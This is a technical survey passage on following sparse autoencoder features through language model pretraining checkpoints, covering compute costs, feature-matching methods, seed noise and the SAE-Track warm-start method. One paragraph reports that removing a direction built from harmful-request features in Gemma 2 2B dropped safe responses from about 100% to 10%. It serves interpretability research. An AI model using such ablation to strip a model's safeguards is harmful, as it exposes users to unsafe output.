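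A dictionary with about 32,000 features needed 40 million distinct tokens. If the same holds for the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder, which is that size, its storage would fall from 210 TB to about 10 TB. The compute for harvesting activations would also fall by a factor of 20. Because harvesting accounts for most of the compute in that analysis, the total would drop from 3.2% of pretraining compute to 0.5%. The largest Pythia-160M crosscoder would need up to 160 million distinct tokens, which would reduce its storage from 39 TB to 8 TB. Its total compute would fall by only about an eighth, because most of it goes to fitting the dictionary.

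Koriagin and colleagues tested only ordinary SAEs on finished models. A crosscoder might need more distinct tokens because it also has to learn features that exist at just a few checkpoints. Repeating tokens also risks missing rare features, as a smaller token budget does. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would have only 40 distinct examples, however often they were repeated, and missing it would barely change explained variance.

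Compressing activations carries a similar risk. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations compressed in different ways. The unexplained variance stayed between 13.55% and 13.61% for every usable method, but the features changed. The paper counts a feature as surviving if its activations correlate above 0.9 with those of some feature in an SAE trained from the same seed on 32-bit activations. The share of features that survived fell from 60.6% with the mildest compression to 37.6% with the strongest.

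Even the mildest method, which stores each value in 16 bits (the 2 bytes assumed in the table above), changed about 40% of the features. A new random seed would probably have changed most of these too. Of the 774 features that also appeared in SAEs trained from two other seeds, about 96% remained. For a checkpoint series, it seems wise to store every checkpoint in the same format and to check the features as well as the reconstruction before compressing further.

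### The memory a joint dictionary needs

With an encoder and a decoder for each of *C* checkpoints, a crosscoder has 2*dFC* weights. For the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, that is

$$2 \times 768 \times 98{,}304 \times 32 \approx 4.8\text{ billion}$$

The crosscoder is therefore about 30 times as large as the model it analyzes. Besides the weights, training requires storing each weight's current gradient and two running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimizer, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. That makes four numbers per weight, which take 16 bytes in full (32-bit) precision, or 77 GB in total.

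An SAE of the same width for a single checkpoint needs only 2.4 GB, and 32 of them can take turns on one processor.

An H100 could only just hold the 77 GB, with little room left for the calculation. The crosscoder computes one score per feature for each token, and Ge and colleagues then decide separately at each checkpoint whether the feature is active, depending on its decoder norm there. They used batches of 2,048 tokens, and keeping all the feature strengths at every checkpoint for one batch in full precision would take another 26 GB.

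The Pythia-6.9B crosscoder has fewer features but wider activations, so it has 8.6 billion weights and requires 137 GB of memory. Extending the Pythia-160M crosscoder to all 154 public checkpoints would take about 370 GB.

### Splitting the dictionary by checkpoint

Ge and colleagues divided the crosscoder among several processors by checkpoint, a method they call head parallelism. With eight processors and 32 checkpoints, each processor holds the encoders and decoders for four checkpoints, about 10 GB in all. A training step then works as follows:

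1. Each processor reads the activations from its own four checkpoints and computes their contribution to every feature's score.
2. The processors exchange these partial scores and add them up, so that each one has the complete scores.
3. Each processor reconstructs the activations of its own checkpoints and updates its own weights.

In step 2, the processors exchange about 0.8 GB of scores per batch, and the backward pass needs a similar exchange. Data parallelism, the simplest way to use several processors, wouldn't solve the memory problem because it gives each one a full copy of the dictionary and a different part of the text. The processors would also have to combine gradients for all 4.8 billion weights, or 19 GB, at every step.

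Splitting the dictionary by feature would also reduce the memory per processor, but each processor would need activations from all 32 checkpoints. With head parallelism, the eight processors together read the 39 TB only once. Ge and colleagues cite this reduction in disk reads as an advantage over the standard method of splitting.

Head parallelism reduces the memory on each processor and the disk traffic, but not the total memory or the number of operations. Ge and colleagues used it on checkpoint series for both Pythia models, but they still list the linear growth of memory and compute as a limitation because it restricts how closely spaced the checkpoints can be. OpenMOSS notes that Ge and colleagues' library can combine head parallelism with the other two ways of splitting the work. A larger group of processors could therefore handle more checkpoints.

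### Sparse kernels

Sparse kernels skip the multiplications for inactive features. They are most useful for cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features read from one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. In a model with 26 layers, such a dictionary has 26 encoders but 351 decoders, because each layer needs one decoder for itself and one for every later layer. The number of decoders grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

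The sparse kernels in Gemma Scope 2 prevent this growth in operations, but the number of weights still grows. McDougall and colleagues split the decoders across many processors to fit the weights in memory.

The saving would be smaller for a crosscoder that covers checkpoints. It has only one encoder and one decoder per checkpoint, so its operations already grow linearly with the number of checkpoints if the number of features stays the same. Sparse kernels could still speed up the decoding and the backward pass, but by the operation count in the previous section, they could save at most a factor of about six.

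*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training steps that run 2.9 times as fast for a cross-layer transcoder. The method fixes the total number of active features per token across all layers, which makes sparse decoding easier to implement and reduces communication between processors.

Both groups worked with finished models. Sparse kernels speed up training but don't shrink the saved activations, so disk speed becomes more important. If a step takes a third of the time, the disks must deliver activations three times as fast.

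### Lower precision

Storing each number in fewer bits saves memory and can speed up the arithmetic, although the number of operations stays the same. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026) compares eleven combinations of precision settings. The main tests used SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on activations from one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B over 500 million tokens.

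Reducing the weights to 16 bits made almost no difference, and neither did 8-bit matrix multiplications. The trouble came from the optimizer's running averages. It showed up at the first token of a sequence, where activations are unusually large (about 14 times the normal length in Gemma). The tests deliberately left these tokens out of training, then measured how well each SAE reconstructed them. The results for Gemma include a sharp rise in error below 16 bits:

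| Weights | Optimizer averages | Error on large inputs, relative to full precision | Memory with 1,048,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 | does not fit on an H100 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.2 | 58 GB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer | 23 | 49 GB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.1 | 49 GB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 66 | 49 GB |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integer | 24 | 83 GB |

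Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so small changes are kept on average instead of always being lost. It removed most of the extra error and made each step only 1.6% slower. The 4-bit version needs more memory than the 8-bit one because of how the software handles its compressed data during an update.

The million-feature SAE in the memory column has 4.8 billion weights, the same number as the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder. This suggests that a crosscoder of that size could train on a single H100 in low precision, although it would have different intermediate values to store. At the measured speed, training on 800 million tokens would take about 44 hours.

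The memory figures also depend on recomputing intermediate values in blocks instead of storing them. For dictionaries with 524,288 features, this halved memory use but made each step 39% slower. chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features, so the million-feature run shows that training at that size works, but not how good the resulting dictionary is.

These tests used finished models, and two of the problems could be worse in a checkpoint series. The first affects SAEs that learn an activation threshold for each feature. With the same settings, these SAEs ended up with 17 active features per token when the optimizer averages were kept in full precision and 70 when they were stored in 8 bits. Keeping only the threshold's averages in full precision mostly fixed this, but the fix was tested with a single seed and in a shorter run. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders also learn thresholds,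 so they would probably need full-precision averages for them too.

The other problem is that standard tests can fail to show the damage. On 113 classification tasks, the 8-bit SAEs scored within the normal variation between seeds, even though their error on large inputs was 23 times as high. If the largest activations grow during pretraining, a low-precision dictionary could fit later checkpoints worse than earlier ones, and a researcher might mistake the difference for a change in the model's features.

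## Separate dictionaries and the matching of their features

The most direct way to follow features through training is to fit an independent SAE to each checkpoint and then match their features. A researcher can add another checkpoint later without redoing the rest. But the dictionaries don't share a numbering, so for every pair of neighbouring checkpoints the researcher has to decide which feature in the later dictionary, if any, continues each feature in the earlier one.

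### Two measures of similarity

Decoder cosine compares directions. For feature *i* in the earlier dictionary and feature *j* in the later one, it is

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

This needs only the weights of the two SAEs. Activation correlation compares what the features respond to. The researcher runs the same text through both checkpoints, records the strengths *f* on every token *s*, and computes

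$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s (f_i(s)-\bar f_i)(f'_j(s)-\bar f'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (f_i(s)-\bar f_i)^2\;\sum_s (f'_j(s)-\bar f'_j)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the text. Either measure can be at most 1.

Once the similarity of every pair is known, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs features even if they have nothing in common, so the researcher discards pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. Each remaining pair counts as a surviving feature. An unpaired feature from the earlier checkpoint counts as a death, and one from the later checkpoint counts as a birth.

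The two measures can give completely different histories. Suppose each dictionary has three features and the text has eight tokens: Monday, Friday, April, June, seven, nine, said and asked.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Strength where active |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (earlier) | (1, 0, 0) | Monday 2, Friday 2 |
| A2 (earlier) | (0, 1, 0) | April 2, June 2 |
| A3 (earlier) | (0, 0, 1) | seven 2, nine 2 |
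| B1 (later) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | April 1, June 3 |
| B2 (later) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Monday 3, Friday 1 |
| B3 (later) | (0, 0, 1) | said 2, asked 2 |

The similarities are as follows, with decoder cosine before the slash and activation correlation after it:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 / −0.29 | 0.60 / 0.87 | 0 / −0.33 |
| A2 | 0.60 / 0.87 | 0.80 / −0.29 | 0 / −0.33 |
| A3 | 0 / −0.29 | 0 / −0.29 | 1.00 / −0.33 |

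Matching by decoder cosine and matching by activation correlation accept no pairs in common. By decoder cosine, the best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3. All three pairs pass a threshold of 0.7, so every feature counts as surviving, although the weekday feature is matched to a month feature. By activation correlation, the best pairing is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects the last pair. By this measure, the weekday and month features survived with new directions, the number feature disappeared, and a feature for verbs of speech appeared.

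*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing features by decoder direction and comparing them by when they fire can give opposite answers, even when both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. Two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire on the same token, or a decoder cosine of 0 and always fire together at proportional strengths.

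Activation correlation seems the safer way to match features across checkpoints, because the model's weights change and a feature's direction can move while its role stays the same. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue similarly in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that decoder directions from different layers describe different sets of activations, so comparing them works for neighbouring layers but poorly for distant ones. Checkpoints far apart in training probably have the same problem.

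Two features can have highly similar directions and still affect the model's output differently. Li (2026) tested this on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li paired features from SAEs with different seeds by decoder cosine, removed each feature of a pair separately, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first one. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

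Li found that a cheaper test, which combines direction and activation, predicts the outcome for nearly all pairs. It compares what the two features add to the activations, and the relative squared error is

$$1 + q^2 - 2\,q\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, and *q* is the ratio of their overall sizes. The error is small only if all three are near 1. That works when both SAEs describe the same model. In the example above, the weekday pair A1–B2 has an error of 1.05, far above Li's limit of 0.25, simply because the direction has moved.

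### Feature histories in two Pythia models

Stecher and colleagues trained 56 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint for each of four layers in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The checkpoints were steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints with the Hungarian algorithm, using activation correlation on a fixed sample of 20,000 tokens, with a threshold of 0.5. A feature counted as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the sample.

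After the sharp early slowdown in births, the rate falls a further tenfold over the rest of training. An appendix gives totals that count every token on which a newborn feature fires:

| | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between checkpoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Births, Pythia-160M (thousands) | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Births, Pythia-410M (thousands) | 1,414 | 287 | 82 |
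| Births per step, Pythia-160M | 1,288 | 17 | 0.7 |

The uneven spacing of the checkpoints could explain part of the fall in the last row. If matching errors produced the same number of false births in every comparison, the rate per step would drop ninefold from the first interval to the second, because the second is nine times as long. But births per comparison also fall in Pythia-160M, from 1,288,000 to 154,000 and then to about 23,000, so the spacing alone can't explain the early burst.

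Features that fired broadly at step 1,000 were much more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter had lineages that reached the final checkpoint, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

They deleted 51 long-lived features from Pythia-160M and 49 from Pythia-410M. These features, which they call persistent carriers, had to be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. At step 1,000, 37 of the carriers in Pythia-160M and 29 of those in Pythia-410M already existed. Persistence can't have been the only requirement, because 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 persisted, which is about 340 lineages and far more than the number of carriers. An appendix indicates that carriers also had to be broad enough for their firing patterns to contain those of many narrower features.

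By step 1,000 the carriers' activations already correlated strongly with their final activations, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the finished carriers' directions with those from step 1,000, the prediction error rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they deleted the carriers. This supports matching features by activation instead of direction. The evidence is partly circular, though, because only features whose activations stayed correlated could become carriers, while their directions were free to change.

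The deletion results have complications too. The experiment also deleted a group of narrow features, which made no difference in Pythia-160M (−0.01 nats) but raised the error in Pythia-410M by 0.24 nats, more than the 0.14 from deleting the broad features with shorter histories. And in Pythia-160M, almost the whole effect came from 19 carriers that respond to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Deleting those 19 raised the error by 0.91 nats (confidence interval 0.06 to 2.55), while deleting the other 32, which include most of the carriers with recognisable meanings, raised it by 0.001.

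### The failed last layer

Layer 11 of Pythia-160M produced no carriers. Its number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. Matching records this as many features dying at once, which inflates the model's count of late deaths.

The model itself did change during that period, according to measurements that don't involve an SAE. The layer's activations grew longer on average, while their largest single values fell from 108 to 15. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they occupy, dropped from 84 to 28 and later to 13. The model's overall loss kept improving. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the SAE could no longer divide up such compressed activations and ended up with about 37 features that fire on every token.

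At the final checkpoint, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model's predictions worse than replacing them with their average, so the SAE had failed. A researcher who looked only at matches would have seen hundreds of features die, but these deaths are weak evidence of which features the model lost.

To rule out undertraining, the team trained an SAE for this layer on ten times as many tokens. It had 38 active features, compared with 37 before. Loss recovery is 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the real activations and 0 if it works no better than their average. The longer training raised it from −0.33 to 0.01, which is still too low for the dictionary to be usable.

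### What a small token budget can support

Each SAE trained for 4,000 steps of 64 activations, or 256,000 tokens (an appendix gives 128,000). The largest Pythia-160M crosscoder in the earlier compute estimates trained on over 3,000 times as many. By the same operation count, the entire Pythia-160M analysis took about 0.002% of pretraining compute. The analysis is therefore easy to repeat, but with so little training, the dictionaries may not have been good enough to match.

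The paper refers readers to an appendix for the explained variance, but no such figures appear there. It reports loss recovery for only three layers: −0.33 for the failed layer, 0.33 for the last layer studied in Pythia-410M, and 0.58 for a middle layer of that model. Even the dictionary with the highest score leaves out much of what its layer contributes to the model's predictions.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how features depend on the token budget. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the small budgets, but the features were not:

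| Token budget | Same partner by encoder and decoder (BatchTopK) | Also cosines above 0.7 (BatchTopK) | Also cosines above 0.7 (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch instead of for each token. The first column of percentages shows how often matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave the same partner. Both can give the same match even when the two features have little in common. For example, both matched a feature for medical topics in the 5-million-token SAE to a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with middling cosines.

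Stecher and colleagues used a twentieth of the smallest budget in this table, so by this strict standard hardly any of their features would be reproducible. The problem is less severe because they matched features by activation with a looser threshold and ignored features that fire on less than 0.5% of tokens. A feature at that limit still fires on about 1,280 of 256,000 tokens, which may be enough to learn it roughly.

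But the restriction to active features leaves out most of the dictionary. At the final checkpoint, only 2,408 of the 196,608 features in the four Pythia-160M dictionaries (1.2%) counted as active. The study can therefore support claims about broad, frequent features, but it can't show when the model acquired a feature for legal citations or a rare name, or how many features it has in total.

A correlation of 0.5 is also a weak requirement, because two rare features that fire equally often and equally strongly reach it if they share half their tokens. Over several checkpoints, a chain of such matches could move from one group of tokens to an entirely different one. For the carriers, the high correlation between step 1,000 and the end of training makes this unlikely, but a researcher would need to run the same check on any other lineage.

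### Random seeds and false births

Even with plenty of data, a failed match doesn't prove that the model changed, because the random seed also affects which features an SAE learns. If two SAEs with 1,000 features each are trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds, and 75% of their features match, the unmatched features will be counted as 250 deaths and 250 births.

Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features in Pythia-160M recur in a second SAE. They then trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A clear meaning is therefore no evidence that a feature will reappear at the next checkpoint.

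Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report much better agreement in *Position* and argue that consistent features are achievable with suitable settings. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, their best TopK SAEs had an average decoder cosine of about 0.80 between paired features. The two results are less contradictory than they look because Paulo and Belrose used twice as many features, studied a different part of the layer, and required both encoder and decoder cosines to exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues averaged only decoder cosines, after choosing the settings that gave the highest agreement.

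The share of features that match across seeds falls as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that, for its Gemini SAEs, 92% of features match in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allows twice as many active features per token, and Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers agreement too. Larger dictionaries are therefore harder to follow through training.

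Frequency matters just as much. In the Pythia-160M SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average cosine between partners rises from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. This affects the interpretation of the survival figures above, which span five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end of training. Survival of 43% corresponds to about 84% of broad features being matched in each comparison, and 0.6% to about 36% of narrow ones. Seed noise alone would produce a difference in the same direction, so some of the narrow features that appear to disappear early may just be hard for an SAE to find twice.

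Training SAEs on more tokens reduces the differences between seeds but doesn't remove them. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. When the researchers increased the token budget from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

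### Measuring the noise at one checkpoint

A researcher can measure this noise by training two SAEs with different seeds at the same checkpoint and matching their features with the same rule and threshold used for neighbouring checkpoints. Since the model is identical, every failed match comes from the SAEs. If 75% of features match between seeds and 74% match between checkpoints, there is no sign that the model gained or lost features.

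If the rate between checkpoints is clearly lower, a rough estimate of true survival is

$$\text{survival} \approx \frac{\text{match rate between checkpoints}}{\text{match rate between seeds}}$$

With 60% of features matched between checkpoints and 75% between seeds, about 80% survived. The formula assumes that hard-to-reproduce features are no more likely than others to disappear from the model. This may well be false for rare features, so it would be better to compute the ratio separately for rare and frequent ones.

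One control per layer isn't enough, because the noise depends on the checkpoint. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Step 0 of a Pythia run also has random weights. A feature at step 1,000 with no partner at step 0 may be new, or the step-0 SAE may have missed it, which is possible because some features for single words exist before training begins. This uncertainty is greatest for the large number of births in the first 1,000 steps.

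The control doubles the fitting compute at each checkpoint where the researcher runs it, but the second SAE can use the same activations. For SAEs as small as those of Stecher and colleagues, the extra compute would be negligible. They repeated the analysis with three more random initialisations for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of carriers at every seed came from features that were broad at birth. But they don't report matching features between two seeds at the same checkpoint, so two runs that each found 51 carriers might have found different ones.

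### Errors along a lineage

A lineage is correct only if every match in it is correct. If each match has probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, a lineage survives *n* comparisons with probability *pⁿ*:

| Correct per comparison | 6 comparisons | 31 comparisons | 153 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18% | 0.01% | about 0 |
| 90% | 53% | 4% | about 0 |
| 95% | 74% | 20% | 0.04% |
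| 99% | 94% | 73% | 21% |

Matching features between consecutive checkpoints takes 6 comparisons for 7 checkpoints, 31 for 32, and 153 for the full set of 154. To trace half the features correctly through 31 comparisons, each comparison has to match 97.8% of them correctly.

Analysing more checkpoints can make it harder to trace a feature through training. As the gaps between checkpoints shrink, fewer of the model's features change from one checkpoint to the next, but separately trained SAEs still differ because each starts from its own random initialisation. Beyond some point, each additional checkpoint mainly adds another chance to lose track of the feature.

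The table underestimates survival for some features because the errors aren't spread evenly. In GPT-2, features reappear 75% of the time on average, and if every feature had that rate, 18% of lineages would remain after 6 comparisons. But 52% of the features reappear at least 95% of the time, and 0.95⁶ is 74%, so at least 38% of all lineages should remain. Most of the survivors would be stable, frequent features, which again makes broad features look more durable than narrow ones.

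Some matching errors end a feature's lineage too early, and others continue it with the wrong feature. The first kind is easier to repair. If a feature has no match at one checkpoint, for example, the search can continue at the next. A researcher can also match every checkpoint directly to the final one, which keeps errors from accumulating across checkpoints but requires comparing models that are much further apart in training.

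### Splits and merges

One-to-one matching cannot represent one feature splitting into several or several merging into one. Suppose the weekday feature splits into one feature for Monday and one for Friday, each with half the original activity. Each half has a similarity of √(1/2), or 0.71, to the original under the activation similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues, which is nearly the same as correlation for rare features. At a threshold of 0.5, the Hungarian algorithm would pair one of them with the old feature and report the other as a birth.

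If the feature splits into *n* equal parts, the similarity is √(1/*n*). With four parts the correlation falls just below 0.5, and the same rule then counts one death and four births, although the model's responses to the text haven't changed. SAEs trained separately on the same model can also differ in this way. One might have a feature for words starting with L, while another has that feature plus one for "lion". In the second SAE, only the "lion" feature activates on that word, a problem known as absorption.

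Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if other features share that counterpart, allows for splits and merges, but in practice it changes the results little. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of matched features overlapped by 98% with those from one-to-one Hungarian matching. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same share of recurring features with both methods. Evidently, most features that one-to-one matching leaves unmatched have no good counterpart.

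Optimal transport is more flexible because it can match one feature to several. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total activity, measured by squared strength. They then move the weight from one dictionary to the other in the way that minimizes the total dissimilarity between matched features, weighted by the amount moved. In the weekday example, half of the old feature's weight would go to Monday and half to Friday. In a very small model, 99% of the weight of a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a feature in another SAE, but made up only 55% of that feature's weight. A one-to-one match would not show this difference.

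The method doesn't by itself identify which features have appeared or vanished. Because all the weight must be transferred, a vanished feature shows up only as a transfer to a dissimilar one. The shares also depend on the text and on a smoothing setting. Suvorikova and colleagues have compared seeds of one model, not checkpoints.

Cao and colleagues use optimal transport differently. They take the tokens on which each feature fires most strongly, represent those tokens by their activations at a single layer, and measure the distance between the two features' sets of activations. Two features can be close even if they fire on different tokens, as long as those tokens have similar activations. The method outperformed matching by decoder direction when they tested it across layers. It could also work across checkpoints, with one checkpoint supplying all the activations, but that would need testing.

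### The compute needed for matching

Comparing two dictionaries with *F* features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors takes about 2*dF*² operations. For the largest size used on Pythia-160M, with 98,304 features, this comes to 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.002% of the compute for fitting one such dictionary on 800 million tokens. However, the table of similarities would take up 39 GB.

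Activation correlation requires running both checkpoints on the same text, but the correlations themselves take little arithmetic because few features are active at once. If each SAE has 32 active features per token, each token adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 products, and a sample of 20,000 tokens requires about 20 million.

The Hungarian algorithm is the slow part of the matching. Its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of features, to about 10¹⁵ steps for 98,304 features, and graphics processors handle this kind of search poorly. Stecher and colleagues had fewer than 1,100 active features per layer in Pythia-160M, so it took them seconds. For a large dictionary, choosing each feature's nearest counterpart is much faster and, as noted above, gives nearly the same result.

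### More reproducible dictionaries

Better matching can't find a feature that one of the SAEs never learned, so some researchers try to make the SAEs themselves agree. The type of SAE matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
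| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature. The older ReLU type is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations less well. Song and colleagues instead found TopK more reproducible than ReLU, apparently because their ReLU SAEs contained many features that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. A researcher would have to test which type is more reproducible on the model being studied.

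Another approach is to train several SAEs on the same activations and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features and trained them briefly. The resulting dictionaries explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. In a checkpoint study, this approach multiplies the compute needed for fitting by the number of SAEs trained at each checkpoint.

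Changing the training loss takes less compute. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty against feature splitting and absorption, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. Both papers deal with finished models. To be useful across checkpoints, these penalties would need to reduce false feature births without hiding real ones.

The measure that takes the least compute may be to start every SAE from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope SAEs share one seed, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on this. Checkpoints close together in training have similar activations, so SAEs that start from the same weights might well develop similar features in the same positions. A stronger measure is to start each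 SAE from the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE, which can preserve the feature numbering.

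## Reusing one checkpoint's dictionary at the next

The least compute-intensive way to examine many checkpoints with a dictionary is to train one SAE and apply it unchanged to all of them. Feature 812 is then the same dictionary entry at every checkpoint, so features don't have to be matched between checkpoints. Running 10 million tokens through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and encoding one layer with a 98,304-feature dictionary takes about 0.3% of pretraining compute. Training that dictionary adds about 0.6%. Training a new one for the same layer at every checkpoint would take about 87%.

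A frozen SAE is limited to describing other checkpoints with the features it learned at its own. Another way to save compute, though less of it, is to retrain the SAE briefly at each checkpoint, starting from its weights at the previous one.

### Applying an SAE unchanged

A frozen SAE can reconstruct activations well even after its features no longer mean what they did. Suppose an SAE represents weekdays with the direction (1, 0, 0) and months with (0, 1, 0), and computes each feature's value as the dot product of its direction with the model's activation. By the next checkpoint, the model's weekday direction has moved to (0.8, 0.6, 0). On "Monday", the frozen SAE now activates the weekday feature at 0.8 and the month feature at 0.6. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the month feature fires on weekdays. The only warning sign is that L0, the number of active features, has risen from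 1 to 2.

Over a whole pretraining run, reconstruction can fail too. *Learning to Read Out* reports that SAEs with 6,144 to 65,536 features, fitted to the final readout of Pythia-160M, explain 76% to 96% of the variance at the final checkpoint but fail on early ones. These SAEs describe the readout's weights instead of activations, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but a dictionary for activations would have the same problem if early checkpoints use directions that the final one no longer uses.

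Most of the evidence on activations comes from comparing base models, which only continue text, with the chat models fine-tuned from them. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features at three depths of six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves.

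*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on this kind of transfer at a much larger scale. It trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to several later versions.

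Transfer doesn't always work. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the base model, and the share of variance explained by the base model's SAE fell only from 68% to 58%. On a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python, the cosine similarity was 0.67, and the SAE's reconstructions were far worse than guessing the average activation. Measuring this similarity takes only a small sample of text, so it would be a sensible test before reusing an SAE at another checkpoint.

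A few unusual tokens can also greatly lower a transferred SAE's score. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE explains 61% of the variance when the evaluation excludes tokens with extremely large activations, compared with 69% for an SAE trained on the chat version. Including those tokens, which make up less than 1% of the text, cuts the transferred SAE's score to 32%. The transferred SAE also activates 126 features per token on the chat model, up from 95 on the base model, the same warning sign as in the weekday example.

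Galichin and colleagues found more direct evidence that features change what they respond to. They selected the 13–17% of tokens on which a base model's activations differed most from its chat version's, and encoded both models' activations with the base model's SAE. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model on such a token were active in both. Some of the disagreement may come from weak features near the TopK cutoff, and other tokens would presumably show more overlap.

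The change can matter for behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, first using the base model and then the chat model. The two lists shared only 5 features. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from the model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from about 100% to 10%. With the base model's 64 features, it fell only to about 70%. A frozen dictionary can therefore help explain a change in the model if the researcher rechecks what each feature responds to instead of reusing the old labels.

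All of these comparisons are between models that had already finished pretraining. They support reusing an SAE between late checkpoints, where the model changes slowly, but provide little evidence about the first few thousand steps.

A frozen SAE can cover more of a training run if it was trained on activations from more than one checkpoint. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains a single TopK SAE on activations pooled from a base model and several checkpoints of its reinforcement learning, then freezes the SAE and applies it to each. This keeps the feature numbering fixed across checkpoints, but the researcher has to collect activations from all of them before training the SAE.

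### How SAE-Track works

Xu and colleagues introduced a method called SAE-Track that needs only one checkpoint at a time. It retrains the SAE at every checkpoint but gives each one a warm start, meaning that training begins from an already trained SAE instead of from random weights. The procedure is:

1. Train an SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint, using a full token budget.
2. Copy its encoder, decoder and offsets to a new SAE.
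3. Run text through the next checkpoint and train the copy briefly on the resulting activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the run.

Feature 812 at step 11,000 began as a copy of feature 812 at step 10,000, so the researcher can follow it by looking up the same index in each SAE and reading the text that activates it most strongly.

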